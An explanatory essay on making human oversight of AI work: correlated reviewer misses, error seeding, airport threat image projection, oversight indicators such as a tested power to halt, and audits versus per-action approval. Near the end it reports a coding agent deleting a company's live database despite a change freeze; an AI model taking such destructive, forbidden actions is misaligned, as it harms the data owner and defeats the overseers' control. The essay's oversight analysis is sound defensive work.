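Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 16% of errors (0.40²). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 28% (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24).

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones, each still misses 40% overall, but both miss (0.05² + 0.75²) ÷ 2, or about 28%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee of why separately written programs fail together. Knight and Leveson then observed the effect in 27 programs written independently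 from the same specification.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task. In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other work. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, two partners together performed no better than one person.

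The formula shows how this can happen. If sharing the task reduces each reviewer's catch rate by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, and the correlation is 0.5, the two reviewers together would miss about 43% of the errors. One careful reviewer working alone, with a 60% catch rate, would miss 40%.

Feedback on individual performance was a simple remedy in Cymek's experiments. Partners who expected it monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. An organisation should therefore record what each reviewer found as well as what the pair found.

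It also helps to have reviewers work separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also better at matching information than at analysing it, so a second reviewer may help least with difficult judgements.

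Independent review takes a lot of work. In the correlated example, a second reviewer checking 10,000 outputs with 100 errors would catch 12 more errors, or about one for every 830 extra reviews. False alarms also rise if either reviewer can reject an output. Two reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of good outputs would together reject up to 19% of them.

Using another AI as the second reviewer would cost less, but leading models often make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among programs written by five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In another experiment, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, voting among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A gain that large may be worth having for code that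 people can test automatically, even if the versions' errors are not independent.

Ghanem prefers conventional checking tools where they exist, because a tool that detects memory errors doesn't depend on what a language model has learned about how normal code looks. Such tools catch only the faults their designers had in mind. A program can pass every check and still behave wrongly because it follows a badly written specification.

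### Planting errors

An organisation can measure how often its first reviewer catches errors by *error seeding*. It secretly adds known errors to the reviewer's ordinary work, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes the rest before they can do harm. Adding a second reviewer or auditing the AI does not provide this measure.

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the organisation can't tell this reviewer apart from one who caught 15. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. Planting 200 errors may take months, unless the organisation pools results from a whole team. The organisation also needs to count false alarms.

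Seeding errors may also keep reviewers searching, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Telling reviewers how they did gives them some of the feedback their work normally lacks.

### How airports do it

Airports have used this method, called *threat image projection*, for years. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

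Officers typically catch 80% to 90% of the planted images. This may overstate their skill, because some images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 planted images from its own machines. The officers judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the object was either in an odd position or somewhere no terrorist would have hidden it. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

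Officers at this airport caught 88% of the images. Even if they caught all of the 34% that were unrealistic, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, since (0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 is 0.82. Unrealistic images therefore can't explain most of the officers' success. Real threats may still be harder to find than any of the stored images, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the scores to overstate real performance.

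The scores are more useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better on certification tests. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advise airports to combine results from enough images and to use a large, representative image library.

There is less evidence that planted images help officers find real threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained officers searched five sets of X-rays. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set, where officers found a larger share of the threats. The improvement lasted into the fifth set, although threats were rare again. This supports the idea behind planting images, but the officers may have improved with practice. A burst of threats in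 one session is also different from an occasional planted image over months of work. Airports can't easily use their own records to check whether planting helps, because real bombs are so rare.

### Planted errors and an AI's own errors

An AI's errors may change after a software update, unlike an airport's stored images of guns. A hospital that keeps planting last year's errors could therefore train its staff to look for problems the current system no longer has.

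Yesil's account of discharge documents shows how much the choice of planted errors matters. Doctors usually corrected unsupported additions, so a hospital that planted only those would have greatly overestimated doctors' ability to find wrongly expanded abbreviations. Omissions need testing too, since *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* notes that clinicians can't always tell from an AI's text what it has left out.

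Ghanem proposes a measure that can help check whether planted errors are a fair test:

ρ = (miss rate on the AI's own errors) ÷ (miss rate on independently planted errors)

If a reviewer misses 50% of the AI's own errors and 20% of the planted ones, ρ is 2.5. Ghanem interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI have the same blind spots, but a high value could also mean that the planted errors were too easy. In either case, the reviewer's results on planted errors would overstate how well they catch the AI's own. To calculate ρ, the organisation first has to find the AI's own errors, so seeding can't replace an audit.

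### Signs that oversight is working

The catch rate shows whether oversight is failing but not why. Ghanem lists conditions for effective review and suggests an indicator for each.

| Condition | What the organisation provides | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers who can do the task themselves and regularly practise it without AI | Unaided catch rate on planted errors |
| Time | More time than a competent review takes | Median review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue |
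| Information | The evidence, its source, the AI's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Items missing from decision records |
| Independent judgement | A rule that reviewers judge first | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first, and rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Regular exposure to planted errors | Changes in the catch rate, and overrides compared with the AI's error rate |
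| Organisational independence | Reviewers from outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | A tested way to stop the system before it does serious harm | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Some of these indicators need very little data. If a reviewer receives 60 alerts an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, each hour of alerts takes three hours to check. Training will not help until the organisation hires more people or sends fewer alerts. If an audit shows that an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors should override it about 12 times in 200 cases. A reviewer who overrides none is almost certainly not checking properly.

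A drill is particularly useful because it tests several people and systems at once. It can reveal that a stop button works but the person on duty doesn't know they are allowed to press it, or has to wait for a manager who is asleep.

Ghanem designed the indicators for software security and has not tested whether they predict a high catch rate. Staff can also satisfy some of them without doing the work, as surgical teams may have done with checklists. A reviewer who must record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer might enter anything just to see it. The organisation can look for this by checking how accurate the first answers are.

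Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* gives a similar list for hospitals: knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. It recommends that hospitals plan for these before buying a system and maintain them until the system is retired. Before signing a contract, a hospital can more easily demand access to records or a way to switch the system off.

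### Price's proposal

All of these measures try to make human review work. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) questions whether medical AI should depend on human review at all. Clinicians often lack the training or time to check an AI, and many places have no suitable clinician. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job is of little use to a community without one if an ophthalmologist must check every answer.

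In the short term, Price wants hospitals to define exactly what they expect clinicians to do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking whether it is correct are different jobs, and a clinician may have time for only one. He also wants hospitals to train clinicians for the role and monitor how well they and the AI perform together.

The Regulatory Review describes his long-term proposal. Regulators and medical organisations would test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, on the assumption that some will operate where there is little medical expertise. After a system went on sale, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples of its work.

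Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the regulator allows no more than 5%. In a trial, specialists catch 60% of its errors, leaving errors in only 4% of cases, so the regulator approves it. Staff in a busy clinic catch only 10% of its errors, leaving errors in 9% of cases. Testing the AI alone would have revealed its 10% error rate before any clinic used it.

The same test could also keep a useful system off the market. A large hospital might be able to use this AI safely because its specialists would bring the error rate below the limit. A regulator could avoid this problem by approving the system only for places with enough expertise, but it would then need evidence that those places catch the errors.

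Random audits can also miss rare errors. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in one case in 1,000, an audit of 40 cases will contain no such mistake 96% of the time. Experts would need to audit about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. To catch rare and severe errors, hospitals would still depend on incident reports and on clinicians who have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

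Doctors also oppose the proposal. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that the American College of Physicians shares the AMA's view that AI should support physicians, not act on its own. In the EU, Article 14 will require human oversight of high-risk systems, so Price's test could supplement a reviewer there but not replace one.

The proposal is strongest as a rule about evidence, much like Green's. The regulator should assume that human review adds little until a developer shows that it works where people will use the system.

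### Harms that can't wait for an audit

Ghanem also favours auditing a sample of actions over approving every one when an AI agent acts very often. The hypothesis is that careful checks of a sample will catch more errors than hurried checks of everything. Nobody has tested this directly, and the arithmetic supports it less than it might seem to.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A tired person who must approve each action before it runs and catches 10% of the errors will stop 10 of them. An auditor who carefully examines a random 5% of the actions and recognises 90% of the errors in that sample will find only four or five, all after they have happened.

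The audit does better than the tired approver only if people learn from it. If 50 of the 100 errors come from one fault, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 50, and fixing the fault would prevent about 50 errors in the next 10,000 actions. The approver might stop five of the 50 without noticing that they share a cause.

This trade is acceptable when someone can undo the errors, but not when the first error could be disastrous. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to freeze changes. The company recovered the data from a backup. Afterwards, the agent's supplier separated live data from development data, made changes easier to reverse and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

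Limits on what an AI may do alone protect people even when nobody is watching. In Ghanem's scheme, an accountable person sets these limits in advance, and the permitted actions should normally be easy to reverse. For example, the AI might block a suspicious internet address for an hour, with an audit later. It can't take actions with severe or permanent effects without a person's informed approval, even when there is no time to get it.

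The limits will sometimes prevent a fast, irreversible action that would have been right. They also depend on somebody correctly judging what is reversible. An hour's block on an internet address is easy to lift, but if the address belongs to a hospital, lifting it won't undo an hour without access to patients' records.
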